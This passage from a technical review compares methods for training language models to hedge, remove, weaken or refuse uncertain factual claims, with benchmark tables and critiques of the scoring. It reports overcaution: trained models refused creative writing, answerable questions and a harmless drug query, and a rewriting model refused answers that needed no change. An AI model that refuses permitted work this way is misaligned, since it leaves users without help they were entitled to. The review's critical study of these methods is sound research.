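The share of supported claims rose in all 16 combinations of model and training data that Wu and colleagues tried, and it usually rose more for Llama, the smaller model. Informativeness fell in every Llama experiment but rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons for Qwen. But GPT-4o, which judged informativeness, was told to ignore whether the answers were true, so a biography that lost ten invented details would count as less informative.

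As intended, UNIT-ref did not significantly change the answers themselves, but its notes were of little use for finding errors. Wu and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of false claims that the note lists and the share of true claims that it leaves out. The models scored 49% to 55%, where chance is 50%. For example, a note that lists 28% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones would score 54%. The notes did poorly partly because the models learned to predict their own uncertainty scores imperfectly, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%. The scores were also a weak guide to truth. Even with the best possible cutoff, the actual scores would have reached only 57% to 66% at separating false claims from true ones.

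### FLAME

A year earlier, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had avoided unfamiliar claims by training on the model's own answers. A small experiment with Llama 2 7B shows why. When the model wrote biographies unaided, 39.1% of the claims were supported, compared with 55.4% when it could use retrieved documents. Yet training on the biographies written with documents produced a model with a lower share of supported claims (35.7%) than training on the unaided ones (37.9%). DPO lowered the share further, to 23.5%, when the biographies written with documents were the preferred answers and the unaided ones were the rejected answers.

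FLAME first trains the model on its own answers to prompts that ask for facts and on human-written answers to the rest, such as requests for a story. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of claims in biographies that were supported from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, and correct ones from 21.1 to 19.9. The next stage uses DPO and also rewards factual answers. The obvious weakness is that the model's own answers contain errors, and the first stage trains on them without checking them.

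### Recall Rewrite

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared UNIT-cut and FLAME with two new methods under the same conditions. One of the new methods, Evidence Rewrite, adds a fact-checker to FLAME. The base model writes an answer and then a version twice as long. An auxiliary model checks the claims against Wikipedia, and only the supported ones go into the training target. The method is similar to LoGU, except that it doesn't add hedges.

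The other method, Recall Rewrite, needs no outside evidence. It starts from a human-written answer and asks the base model about each claim:

1. An auxiliary model, GPT-5-mini, lists the knowledge that the answer requires. The list includes unstated knowledge, such as the number of lines in a haiku. Claims that need no special knowledge, such as opinions and simple inferences, stay in the answer without a test.
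2. For each of the other claims, GPT-5-mini writes five questions that should make sense on their own and not give away the answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether each of the ten answers states the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions got an answer that states it, and no more than two questions got an answer that contradicts it.
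6. GPT-5-mini removes the unknown claims with as few edits as possible. If too little remains, the training target becomes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

The human-written answers come from OASST1, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote to train assistants. For Qwen3 4B, testing about 39,900 claims required almost 400,000 short answers from the base model. The calls to GPT-5-mini cost $44. The test classed 79% of the claims as known. Of the 3,467 training targets, 302 became refusals, and half of the others kept at least 97% of their original length.

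For the prompt "what is dark matter", the human-written answer says that dark matter is a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field, and that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. One of the five questions about the second claim asked roughly how much of the universe's matter is dark matter, and all ten answers gave 27%. None of the five questions got an answer that stated the claim, and all five got answers that contradicted it. The claim therefore failed both conditions, and the training target keeps only the first claim.

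The removed claim is true. The 27% figure is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, not of matter. One of the ten answers also puts ordinary matter at about 5%, which is enough to correct the mistake, since 27/(27 + 5) is 84%. Recall Rewrite only avoids training the model to state a figure that it doesn't have. It doesn't teach the model the right figure or correct the wrong one, so a user who asks directly may still get 27%. Sample agreement would do worse here because it would train the model to state 27% with full confidence, while a fact-checker's verdict would keep the 85%.

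### What the rule lets through

The rule is strict about contradictions and lenient about answers that miss the point. Suppose each answer states the claim with probability $p$ and otherwise contradicts it, independently of the others. The claim then passes only if at least three of the five questions get two correct answers, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^{2k}\,(1-p^2)^{5-k}.$$

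This comes to 10% for $p = 0.5$, 48% for $p = 0.7$ and 95% for $p = 0.9$. But if the other answers are merely off the point, the claim needs only two questions with one good answer each, and it passes 59% of the time even at $p = 0.2$. (Real answers to similar questions are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.)

In one answer about Warsaw, the claim that the city became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 counted as unknown. Seven of ten answers supported it, but the other three, each to a different question, named the wrong city. Only four answers supported the claim that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, but it was known because the other six did not contradict it. About a fifth of all the removed claims had no contradicting answer and failed only because too few answers stated them.

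GPT-5-mini also refused too readily when it rewrote the answers. Seven of the 302 refusals replaced answers that had lost no claims, including one to a logic puzzle about pizza. In 114 of the refusals, at most a quarter of the replaced answer's tested claims were unknown, and more than half of these 114 answers contained program code.

### Results for Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B

Becker and colleagues asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The table leaves out claims that the fact-checker could neither confirm nor refute. The numbers of false claims are calculated from the published shares.

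| Qwen3 4B, biographies | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Supported share | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |
| Alibaba's own chat version | 243 | 6,100 | 4,000 | 60.5% | 79.3 |

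Recall Rewrite gave the highest supported share of the five methods, but it lost half of the supported claims and made the model refuse half of the requests. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims and lost almost no supported ones, so it is the better choice for someone who wants as much correct information as possible. FLAME did not help here, perhaps because a 4-billion-parameter model makes more mistakes in its own answers than the 70-billion-parameter model in the original work.

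The FActScore of 76.4 depends on how one counts refusals. Becker and colleagues average the supported share over all 500 requests and give each refusal 100%. Since 252 refusals contribute 25,200 of the $500 \times 76.4 = 38,200$ points, the 248 actual biographies average only 52.4. The same calculation for other ways of counting gives:

| Score for a refusal | SFT on the original answers | UNIT-cut | Recall Rewrite |
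|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.1 | 43.1 | 76.4 |
| Left out of the average | 33.6 | 42.8 | 52.4 |
| 0% | 33.3 | 42.5 | 26.0 |

A model that refused everything would score 100 by the first method. Min and colleagues' original FActScore excludes refusals. Under that scoring, Recall Rewrite still comes first, but with a much smaller lead. If refusals score zero, Recall Rewrite comes last of the three. Becker and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects a more cautious model, not better biographies at equal coverage.

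The refusals were well chosen, though. The model trained on the original answers wrote about 248 of the 252 people that Recall Rewrite refused to describe, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Only one of the refused people, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, received a mostly correct biography.

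For the other 248 people, whom both models described, the supported share was 49% after ordinary SFT and 56% after Recall Rewrite. So of the 20-point rise from 36.0% to 56.2%, about 12 points came from refusing to write about people the model knew little about, and about 8 from more accurate biographies of the rest. Refusing also lost fewer supported claims for each false one it removed. It removed roughly 5,100 false claims and 1,400 supported ones, while the shorter biographies removed 1,900 false claims and 1,100 supported ones.

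How often the model refuses depends heavily on a small part of the training data. Becker and colleagues repeated the training with the same test for known claims but with 100 refusals instead of 302. The model then refused 66 biographies, and its supported share was 43.9%, slightly below that of UNIT-cut. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore comes from about 200 refusals in a training set of almost 3,500 answers. A separate experiment that varied only the share of known claims gives more direct evidence that the choice of claims also matters.

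On WildHallu, where the models were more accurate to begin with, the differences were smaller. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, but it refused 55 times and produced about a quarter fewer supported claims. Some refusals were clearly unnecessary. For example, ordinary SFT produced 21 claims about the blood thinner Lovenox, all correct, while Recall Rewrite refused to answer.

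The results for OLMo 3 7B point in the same direction but are weaker on biographies:

| OLMo 3 7B | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: supported share | WildHallu: supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |
| Official chat version | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

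The official chat versions of both models had far more training, including reinforcement learning. On biographies, they made more supported claims than Recall Rewrite, and a higher share of their claims were supported. For OLMo, Recall Rewrite did better than the official chat version on WildHallu.

Training on refusals had side effects beyond factual requests. On a test of following format instructions, the Qwen model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It also refused more questions about things that do not exist, which is desirable, but it could not reliably tell them from questions about real things. On a test set where half the questions mention invented concepts and so have no answer, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. The published precision implies that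 it also refused 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% after ordinary SFT.

### Refusing by semantic entropy

Recall Rewrite refuses when too few claims survive. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, decide for the question as a whole. Their model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers each training question ten times, and an auxiliary model groups the $M = 10$ answers by meaning. With $|C_i|$ answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

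$$-\sum_i \frac{|C_i|}{M}\log\frac{|C_i|}{M}.$$

If six answers name Aarhus and four name Odense, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten answers differ, it is 2.30. When the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the training target becomes "I don't know the answer"; otherwise, it remains the model's usual answer. Creating these labels doesn't require correct answers, but Tjandra and colleagues used them to choose the best of nine thresholds.

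They also proposed a score that penalises both errors and unnecessary refusals. For $D$ questions with $C$ correct and $I$ incorrect answers, the *accuracy-engagement distance* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}.$$

A perfect score on this measure is 0. A model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time scores 0.30, while one that refuses everything scores 0.71. The measure penalizes refusals heavily, since declining to answer improves the score only if the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. The more the model already refuses, the lower that chance has to be.

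When the model had to answer in a full sentence, training reduced the distance by 4% on new questions from the same collections, from 0.380 for the untrained model to 0.364. With answers of a few words, the distance fell from 0.467 to 0.428. Tjandra and colleagues report reductions of up to 30%, but these are relative to an earlier method that treats two wordings of the same answer as different. When a smaller classifier replaced the auxiliary model for grouping the answers, the distance rose to 0.411.

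Refusing to answer makes sense when a question has a single answer. If this method treated a biography the same way, one doubtful birth year could lead the model to withhold the whole biography, including everything it would have gotten right. Tjandra and colleagues leave paragraphs and biographies to future work.

### Making a vaguer claim

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces a doubtful claim with a less specific one, much as someone who doesn't know the year of an event might give the decade. In the paper's example, a model asked to name the largest US city most often answers Los Angeles, which is wrong. The answer "a coastal city" is right, because New York is also on the coast.

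The method samples 100 answers per question and groups those that mean the same. It then builds a series of growing sets, starting with the most common answer and adding others in order of similarity. For example, if the model most often dates Brexit to 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside. One of the researchers marked by hand which sampled answers fitted each of 53 claims. Of the answers that fitted a claim, 81% belonged to the intended set, and 91% of the answers in the intended set fitted the claim.

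A separate group of questions with known answers then determines how large the set must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. This "conformal" step gives a statistical guarantee for the average error rate on similar questions, not for any particular answer.

How vague a claim must be to be correct depends on the question. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model wrongly said Kyiv. Its next version, a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The answer became correct only when the model dropped the region and said "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

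When its answers were vague enough, Llama 3 8B made fewer errors than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. GPT-4o answers 38% of them correctly. Llama 3 8B also did much better than a model that refused the questions it was least certain about. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which accepts any relevant answer that is consistent with the truth, however vague. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how much new information the answers contained, and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose.

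Since drawing 100 samples per question takes a lot of compute, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rewrite a single claim to a requested level of confidence, from "guess" to "certain". In tests on claims from biographies, the share of supported claims rose with the requested confidence, while the same model without this training did not follow the requests consistently. The trained model edits existing claims, so a biography still needs a second step after it is written.

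### What the reader loses

Take Ilse Varga's biography again, in which the model gives 1891 as her birth year and the encyclopedia gives 1894. The four responses to doubt would treat the year like this:

| Response | What the biography says | What the reader loses | How the tests above score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "She was probably born in 1891." | A clear answer | LoGU's accuracy leaves the claim out |
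| Removal | Nothing about her birth year | The year, and any sign that it is missing | The claim no longer counts |
| Weakening | "She was born in the 1890s." | The exact year | The claim counts as correct |
| Refusal | "I cannot answer." | The year and everything else about her | The whole answer counts as 100% supported (Recall Rewrite) |

Either dropping or weakening uncertain claims can raise a published accuracy score without giving the reader new information, so the scores of different methods are hard to compare.

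Hedging keeps the most information, including true claims like the 85% for dark matter, but some readers will remember a birth year and forget the "probably" before it. LoGU uses admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born", which avoid this problem and still tell the reader what to look up.

Removing uncertain claims makes an answer shorter and easier to read, but readers can't tell what is missing. A missing birth year does little harm. If a description of a medicine leaves out one dangerous interaction because the model could not recall it reliably, however, the list of interactions still looks complete. A refusal is at least obvious, and readers lose little when most of the answer would have been false, as with Maja Jager, though they lose far more when the model refuses to describe Lovenox.

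Weakening a claim works well when the possible answers are close together, as years often are. It helps little with Varga's supposed Haller Prize, because Varga may have won no prize at all. A vague statement can also hide a gap in the model's knowledge just as well as removing the claim does. One of the human-written answers for Recall Rewrite said that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. This is true, but the base model did not recall it. GPT-5-mini was supposed to remove the claim but instead wrote that groundhogs eat "a modest amount".

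## Tests on new subjects, tasks and answer lengths

Many of the results so far come from test requests that resemble the training data. Users also ask about other things, so learned hedging needs to work on less familiar requests too. A test can differ from the training data in four ways. The request can be about a new entity, such as a person who never appears in the training answers. The subject can change from people to diseases, or the task from writing biographies to solving mathematics problems. The length of the answer can also change, from a page about Ilse Varga to just her date of birth. Many tests combine several of these changes.

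| Training | Test | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Summary distillation, on paragraphs about TriviaQA questions | Jeopardy! questions | New questions on similar subjects |
| Summary distillation | School science (SciQ) and biomedicine (BioASQ) | Subject |
| Summary distillation | Biographies | Task |
| LoGU, on biographies, LongFact and WildHallu | ASQA, ambiguous questions with long answers | Task |
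| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), on one-sentence PopQA answers | Natural Questions and TriviaQA | Style and difficulty of the questions |
| LoGU-style training, on short answers, long answers or both | UNCLE | Length |

UNIT and Recall Rewrite also crossed tasks, since their training answers covered general questions and the tests asked for biographies.

### Were the test entities new?

A new entity is the mildest of the four changes, but none of the studies in the table tests it alone. For FUT, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* splits the PopQA questions at random, so the training data might ask who directed a film and the test might ask who wrote it. Yang and colleagues took the training data and the main tests for LoGU from the same three collections and describe no split between them. LongFact has 1,140 questions and supplied 29,160 SFT examples for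 Mistral. Even if every question was used, that is about 26 examples per question. After that much repetition, a model might remember that a certain birth date came with "I am not sure". This would look like good hedging in the test but would not extend to other people.

Summary distillation has a weaker version of the problem. Its test questions are new, but trivia collections cover the same famous people and books, so some entities probably occur in both the training and test data.

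### LoGU on ASQA

ASQA doesn't overlap with the three training collections, so it indirectly tests how much LoGU relies on memory. Its questions are ambiguous, and a good answer covers several readings. They still ask for encyclopedic facts, so they differ only moderately from the training data. The numbers of correct claims below follow from the published accuracy and numbers of false claims.

| | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, correct / false claims | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, correct / false claims |
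|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.3% | 9.9 / 4.0 | 77.9% | 13.7 / 3.9 |
| Instruction to express uncertainty | 73.4% | 4.8 / 1.7 | 79.3% | 6.6 / 1.7 |
| LoGU, SFT only | 79.9% | 9.9 / 2.5 | 82.4% | 14.8 / 3.2 |
| LoGU, SFT and DPO | 84.3% | 8.4 / 1.6 | 87.3% | 13.9 / 2.0 |

These results are better than LoGU's on biographies. Llama made about half as many false claims and lost no correct ones, whereas its biographies lost 45% of their correct claims. The plain instruction removed false claims just as well, but also removed half of the correct ones.

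WildHallu is a useful comparison because Mistral starts at almost the same accuracy there (71.5%) as on ASQA. Training cut Mistral's false claims by 58% on WildHallu and 61% on ASQA. Uncertain accuracy, the share of hedged facts that the model gets wrong when asked directly, was 61.8% on WildHallu and 68.9% on ASQA. Llama's false claims fell by 57% on WildHallu and 48% on ASQA, and its uncertain accuracy was 52.8% and 55.2%. If LoGU depended heavily on remembering its training entities, both models should have done clearly worse on ASQA, but they didn't.

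### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on other question sets

Eikema and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 932 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The first four rows give faithfulness (cMFG) and the last three give accuracy.

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, prompt to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
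| Faithfulness, woven-in hedges | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness, appended hedges | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness, confidence as a number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy before training | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy, woven-in hedges | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy, appended hedges | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Eikema and colleagues don't consider these sets strictly out of domain, since all three ask for short facts. But the sets differ greatly in difficulty. The untrained model answers fewer than a quarter of the PopQA questions correctly and two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions, yet faithfulness hardly changed. The scores for woven-in hedges are again close to the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging everything equally, so they are good evidence of transfer only if the model kept using its full range of hedges, as it did on PopQA.

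Accuracy fell most on Natural Questions, by 3.3 to 3.6 points, about twice the standard error of a single accuracy figure. The untrained model reached 48.0% there when prompted to express uncertainty, but the scoring accepts any answer that contains the right name, and a hesitant answer may contain more than one name.

### From trivia to science, medicine and biographies

Band and colleagues tested summary distillation on subjects further from its training subjects. They trained Llama 2 7B only on paragraphs about trivia questions, then tested it on school science exam questions and on biomedical questions written by experts. For the 500 biographies, they scored every objective claim instead of one answer per paragraph. The table gives separate results for the model after SFT and after the further stage of reinforcement learning (RL). "Ordinary paragraphs" means Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on its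 own paragraphs without hedges, and "new summaries" means Claude's summaries of eight new paragraphs per test question.

| Test set | Ordinary paragraphs, ECE | After SFT, accuracy | After SFT, ECE | After RL, accuracy | After RL, ECE | New summaries, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.388 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 | 0.112 |
| Jeopardy! | 0.379 | 62.5% | 0.162 | 65.7% | 0.088 | 0.104 |
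| SciQ | 0.449 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 | 0.295 |
| BioASQ | 0.625 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 | 0.374 |
| Biographies | 0.619 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 46.8% | 0.266 | not tested |

Jeopardy! is so similar to TriviaQA that the results barely differ. Calibration error rises sharply on the science questions, and the last column helps to explain why. The SFT model's error is 0.054 higher than that of the new summaries on TriviaQA but only 0.015 higher on BioASQ, so drawing eight new samples for each biomedical question would have helped very little. The poor calibration on these questions comes mainly from the samples, which often give the same wrong answer. The RL model did better than the new summaries on both science sets, even though its rewards came only from trivia.

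The calibration errors also show how little the model's overall confidence changed between subjects. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is

$$\text{average confidence} = \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE},$$

and in general it can't be higher than this. For the RL model, the sum is 76% on TriviaQA, 75% on Jeopardy!, 78% on SciQ, 73% on BioASQ and 73% on biographies. Accuracy fell by 26 points from TriviaQA to BioASQ, while average confidence probably fell by only two or three.

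A model that attached "75% sure" to everything, with the same accuracy, would have an ECE of 0.10 on TriviaQA, 0.18 on SciQ, 0.36 on BioASQ and 0.28 on biographies. Each figure is within about 0.03 of the real model's ECE, so the ECE alone gives no evidence that the real model was less confident on the harder biomedical questions. However, Band and colleagues' plots of accuracy against confidence show that it used a range of confidence levels on each set. The hedges seem to have remained somewhat informative within each subject, but the model didn't adjust them for the difference between subjects.

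Biographies are a new task at a familiar length, since the model had also trained on paragraphs. SFT raised the share of correct claims from 38.1% to 44.5%, which is surprising because the training adds no facts. Band and colleagues attribute this to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Their example is a paragraph about Rory Byrne, a South African racing car designer. The RL model gives a 75% chance that he worked "for Formula 1 teams like Ferrari and McLaren" and expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. It states with 90% confidence that he has won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism.

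### Short and long answers to the same questions

Yang and colleagues built UNCLE to compare short and long answers about the same facts. It has 3,932 long requests about 1,066 entities from Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and each fact in a request also has its own short question. For *V for Vendetta*, the long request asks for a paragraph covering the running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. The short questions ask for the same six facts one at a time. GPT-4o compares the answers with Wikidata, and in a check of 100 samples its error rate was 5% for long answers and 3% for short ones. The reference answers also have gaps. The only distribution format listed for this film is video on demand, so a model that mentions DVDs might lose a point.

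In addition to factual accuracy and uncertain accuracy, UNCLE reports three measures, which rely on its five-attempt test of what a model knows:

- the share of known facts that the answer states correctly
- the share of unknown facts that the answer hedges
- *expression accuracy*, the share of all facts that are either known and stated correctly or unknown and hedged.

If a share $k$ of the facts is known, expression accuracy is

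$$\text{EA} = k \cdot \frac{\text{known, stated correctly}}{\text{known}} + (1-k)\cdot\frac{\text{unknown, hedged}}{\text{unknown}}.$$

For Llama 3 8B, $k$ is about 0.615, so a model that hedged everything would score 38.5%.

Yang and colleagues first asked ten models that had not had this training, most of them from 2023 and 2024, to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, none hedged more than 6% of its unknown facts. GPT-4 hedged the most, but only 14% of its hedges were on unknown facts, about the same as if it had hedged at random.

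They then trained separate versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on long answers, on short answers, and on a mixture with 70% long answers. All three versions used about 40,000 SFT examples and 20,000 DPO examples. The short answers came from TriviaQA and the long ones from LoGU's three collections. Yang and colleagues used UNCLE only for testing, but they don't report checking whether its people or films also occur in the training data.

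The published measures leave out how often a model hedges facts it knows, but one can calculate this. Take Llama after training on long answers, tested on short questions. It hedged 71.3% of the unknown facts, which make up 38.5% of all facts, so hedged unknown facts are 27% of the total. Uncertain accuracy was 55.0%, so hedges of all kinds cover 0.27/0.55, or about half of the questions. The other 22% or so are known facts, which means that the model hedged 37% of what it knew. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

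| Training answers | Long answers: unknown facts hedged | Long answers: known facts hedged | Short answers: unknown facts hedged | Short answers: known facts hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction only | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, short | 13% | 9% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 34% | 17% | 38% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, long | 41% | 17% | 71% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction only | 2% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
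| Mistral 7B, short | 11% | 7% | 46% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B, mixed | 43% | 26% | 28% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, long | 38% | 18% | 58% | 39% |

Training on short answers hardly transferred to long ones. When asked about facts one at a time, Llama hedged 39% of those it didn't know and 14% of those it knew. In long answers, it hedged 13% of the unknown facts and 9% of the known ones. The facts were the same in both tests, so an unfamiliar subject can't explain the drop.

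The form of the short training targets may partly explain this. If even one of ten sampled answers to a trivia question was wrong, the target became a refusal, such as "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". That reply works for a single question, but not within a paragraph where five of the six requested facts are correct.

Training on long answers carried over to short questions but led to too many hedges. The long-trained Llama hedged its answers to about half of the short questions. This raised its factual accuracy from 63.3% to 79.3%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 89.2% to 61.0%. It still separated known from unknown facts better than the short-trained Llama did, while the two Mistral models did so about equally well. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones but not the reverse. The difference may partly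 come from subject matter, because the long training answers describe people and other entities, much as UNCLE's requests do, while the short ones are about trivia.

Mixed training gave the highest expression accuracy on long answers, at 53.6% for Llama and 53.7% for Mistral, compared with 51.1% and 52.0% after training on long answers alone. The lead is small, and Yang and colleagues chose the 70% share after comparing several mixtures on UNCLE, a choice that would favour the mixed models. On short questions, however, the mixed Mistral model hedged fewer unknown facts than either the short-trained or long-trained model.

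Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model hedged the same fact in both formats, but some of those figures conflict with the rates above. They report that the short-trained Llama hedged 40% of facts in both formats, although its other scores imply it hedged only about 11% of facts in long answers.

None of these transfer studies reports results by the number of claims in an answer or by a claim's position. Since Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that later facts in an answer are more often wrong, a model would need to hedge more as the answer goes on. UNCLE's long requests list their facts in a known order, so they would suit a test of whether it does.

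### Learning confidence scores on one dataset

The methods above teach a model to judge its confidence and phrase the hedge in a single step. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) separates these tasks. Its method, RLMF, trains a model to put a confidence score on every sentence, and another model then turns the scores into hedges.

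The first step uses 2,000 questions from PopQA. The model writes a group of answers to each question, which also serve as the samples for measuring agreement. The reward is higher the closer each sentence's score $c_i$ is to its sample agreement $g_i$. It also includes terms for correctness, calibration and format, so the method requires known correct answers, which FUT doesn't. Standard reinforcement learning then makes an answer more likely the further its reward exceeds the group's average.

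RLMF adds a prediction. After each answer, the model estimates what share of its scores are close to the sample agreement. With $F_{\text{pred}}$ for this estimate and $F_{\text{gold}}$ for the actual share,

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

If the answer is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the excess by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of an answer's four sentences have accurate scores, and its weighted faithfulness reward is 0.20 above average. The excess becomes 0.40 if the model predicts 0.75 ($Z = 1$) and 0.35 if it predicts 0.25 ($Z = 0.75$).

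Even a bad prediction is therefore penalized only slightly, and the main effect is that above-average faithfulness counts for almost twice as much. Some of RLMF's advantage over standard reinforcement learning might come from this extra weight, not from the predictions.

In the second step, at query time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the answer and a few suitable hedges for each score, and rewrites the text. A developer can change the style of the hedges without retraining, but every answer needs a call to a second model.

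Liu and colleagues tested the result on ten tasks, including PopQA itself, general knowledge, mathematics and questions with no answer. They measured faithfulness with a revised version of cMFG, so the scores are not directly comparable with those above. The table gives the score on PopQA and the average over the other nine tasks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B, other tasks | Qwen3 8B, PopQA | Qwen3 8B, other tasks |
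|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| FUT (SFT) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| RLMF, scores | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, after rewriting | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

RLMF's performance barely dropped on the new tasks, and rewriting the scores as words lowered it only slightly. Both small models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which were given a special prompt. RLMF averaged 0.80 to 0.81 over the ten tasks whether it was trained on mathematical word problems, a test of hallucination detection, or a set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

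The averages Liu and colleagues report don't support their claim that FUT's benefits are largely confined to tasks like the one it trained on. With Llama, FUT scored only slightly lower on the other tasks than on PopQA, and with Qwen it scored higher on them. FUT was less faithful than RLMF on every task, including PopQA, so poor transfer isn't its main weakness in this comparison. It also reduced Qwen's average accuracy from 55% to 38%, while accuracy with RLMF was 57%. The clearest failure to transfer was standard reinforcement learning with Qwen, which improved the model on PopQA but made it worse than the untrained model on the other tasks.

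The comparison with SFT is uneven because RLMF had correct answers to learn from and a separate model to phrase its hedges. RLMF also began with an SFT stage that taught the output format and suitable answer lengths for different tasks, so "trained on one dataset" describes only the reinforcement learning. Most of the ten tasks have a single final answer, so it's unclear how well the scores would work in a biography with 35 claims.

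### Correcting confidence at query time

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the original model unchanged and do all the work when a user asks a question. The method can start from sample agreement, token probabilities or how confident the original answer sounds to a panel of language models. It represents this signal as a distribution instead of a single number. If seven of ten sampled answers agree, for example, the method uses a Beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3, which has a mean of 0.7. A correction then adjusts the mean $\mu$:

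$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr).$$

Here $\text{logit}(\mu)$ is $\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The method fits $w$ and $b$ to answers already marked right or wrong. It then looks up hedges whose usual interpretation is closest to the corrected distribution, and a language model adds them to the answer. To build the list of hedges, Yeh and colleagues had language models put each phrase into many statements and rate how confident those statements sounded.

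Calibration improved by up to 58% in tests of five models on MMLU, a reading test and a set of common misconceptions. The "faithfulness" score improved by up to 66%, but it measures how much the truth would surprise a reader, so it is closer to calibration than to agreement with the model's own uncertainty. These results are within-domain, meaning the labelled answers used for the correction resemble the test questions.

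A correction fitted on one subject can be wrong for another. Suppose a model, roughly like Band and colleagues' RL model, sounds 75% confident on average but is right 65% of the time on trivia and 39% on biomedical questions. With $w$ fixed at 1, trivia needs $b = -0.48$ and biomedicine needs $b = -1.55$. Using the trivia value for biomedical questions would make the system express 65% confidence in answers that are right 39% of the time.

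Correcting this requires labelled biomedical answers and refitting two numbers, whereas a fine-tuned model would probably need more training. But the system then has to recognise which questions are biomedical. Like isotonic regression, the correction keeps answers in the same order if $w$ is positive, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject any better than the original signal did.

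## Tests of whether the hedges reflect the model's own knowledge

Training could lead a model to write "I am not sure when Ilse Varga was born" in at least three ways. The model may have learned to use its *own uncertainty*, an internal sign that it can't recall this particular date. It may have learned the *usual difficulty* of different kinds of facts, for example that birth years and details about little-known botanists are often wrong. Or it may have *copied a style* in which biographies contain a few admissions of ignorance at arbitrary points.

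These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Training on another model's errors | Placing the training hedges at random | Two similar facts, one known to the model and one not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty | Hedges fit less well where the models know different things | Hedges stop tracking knowledge | The model hedges only the unknown one |
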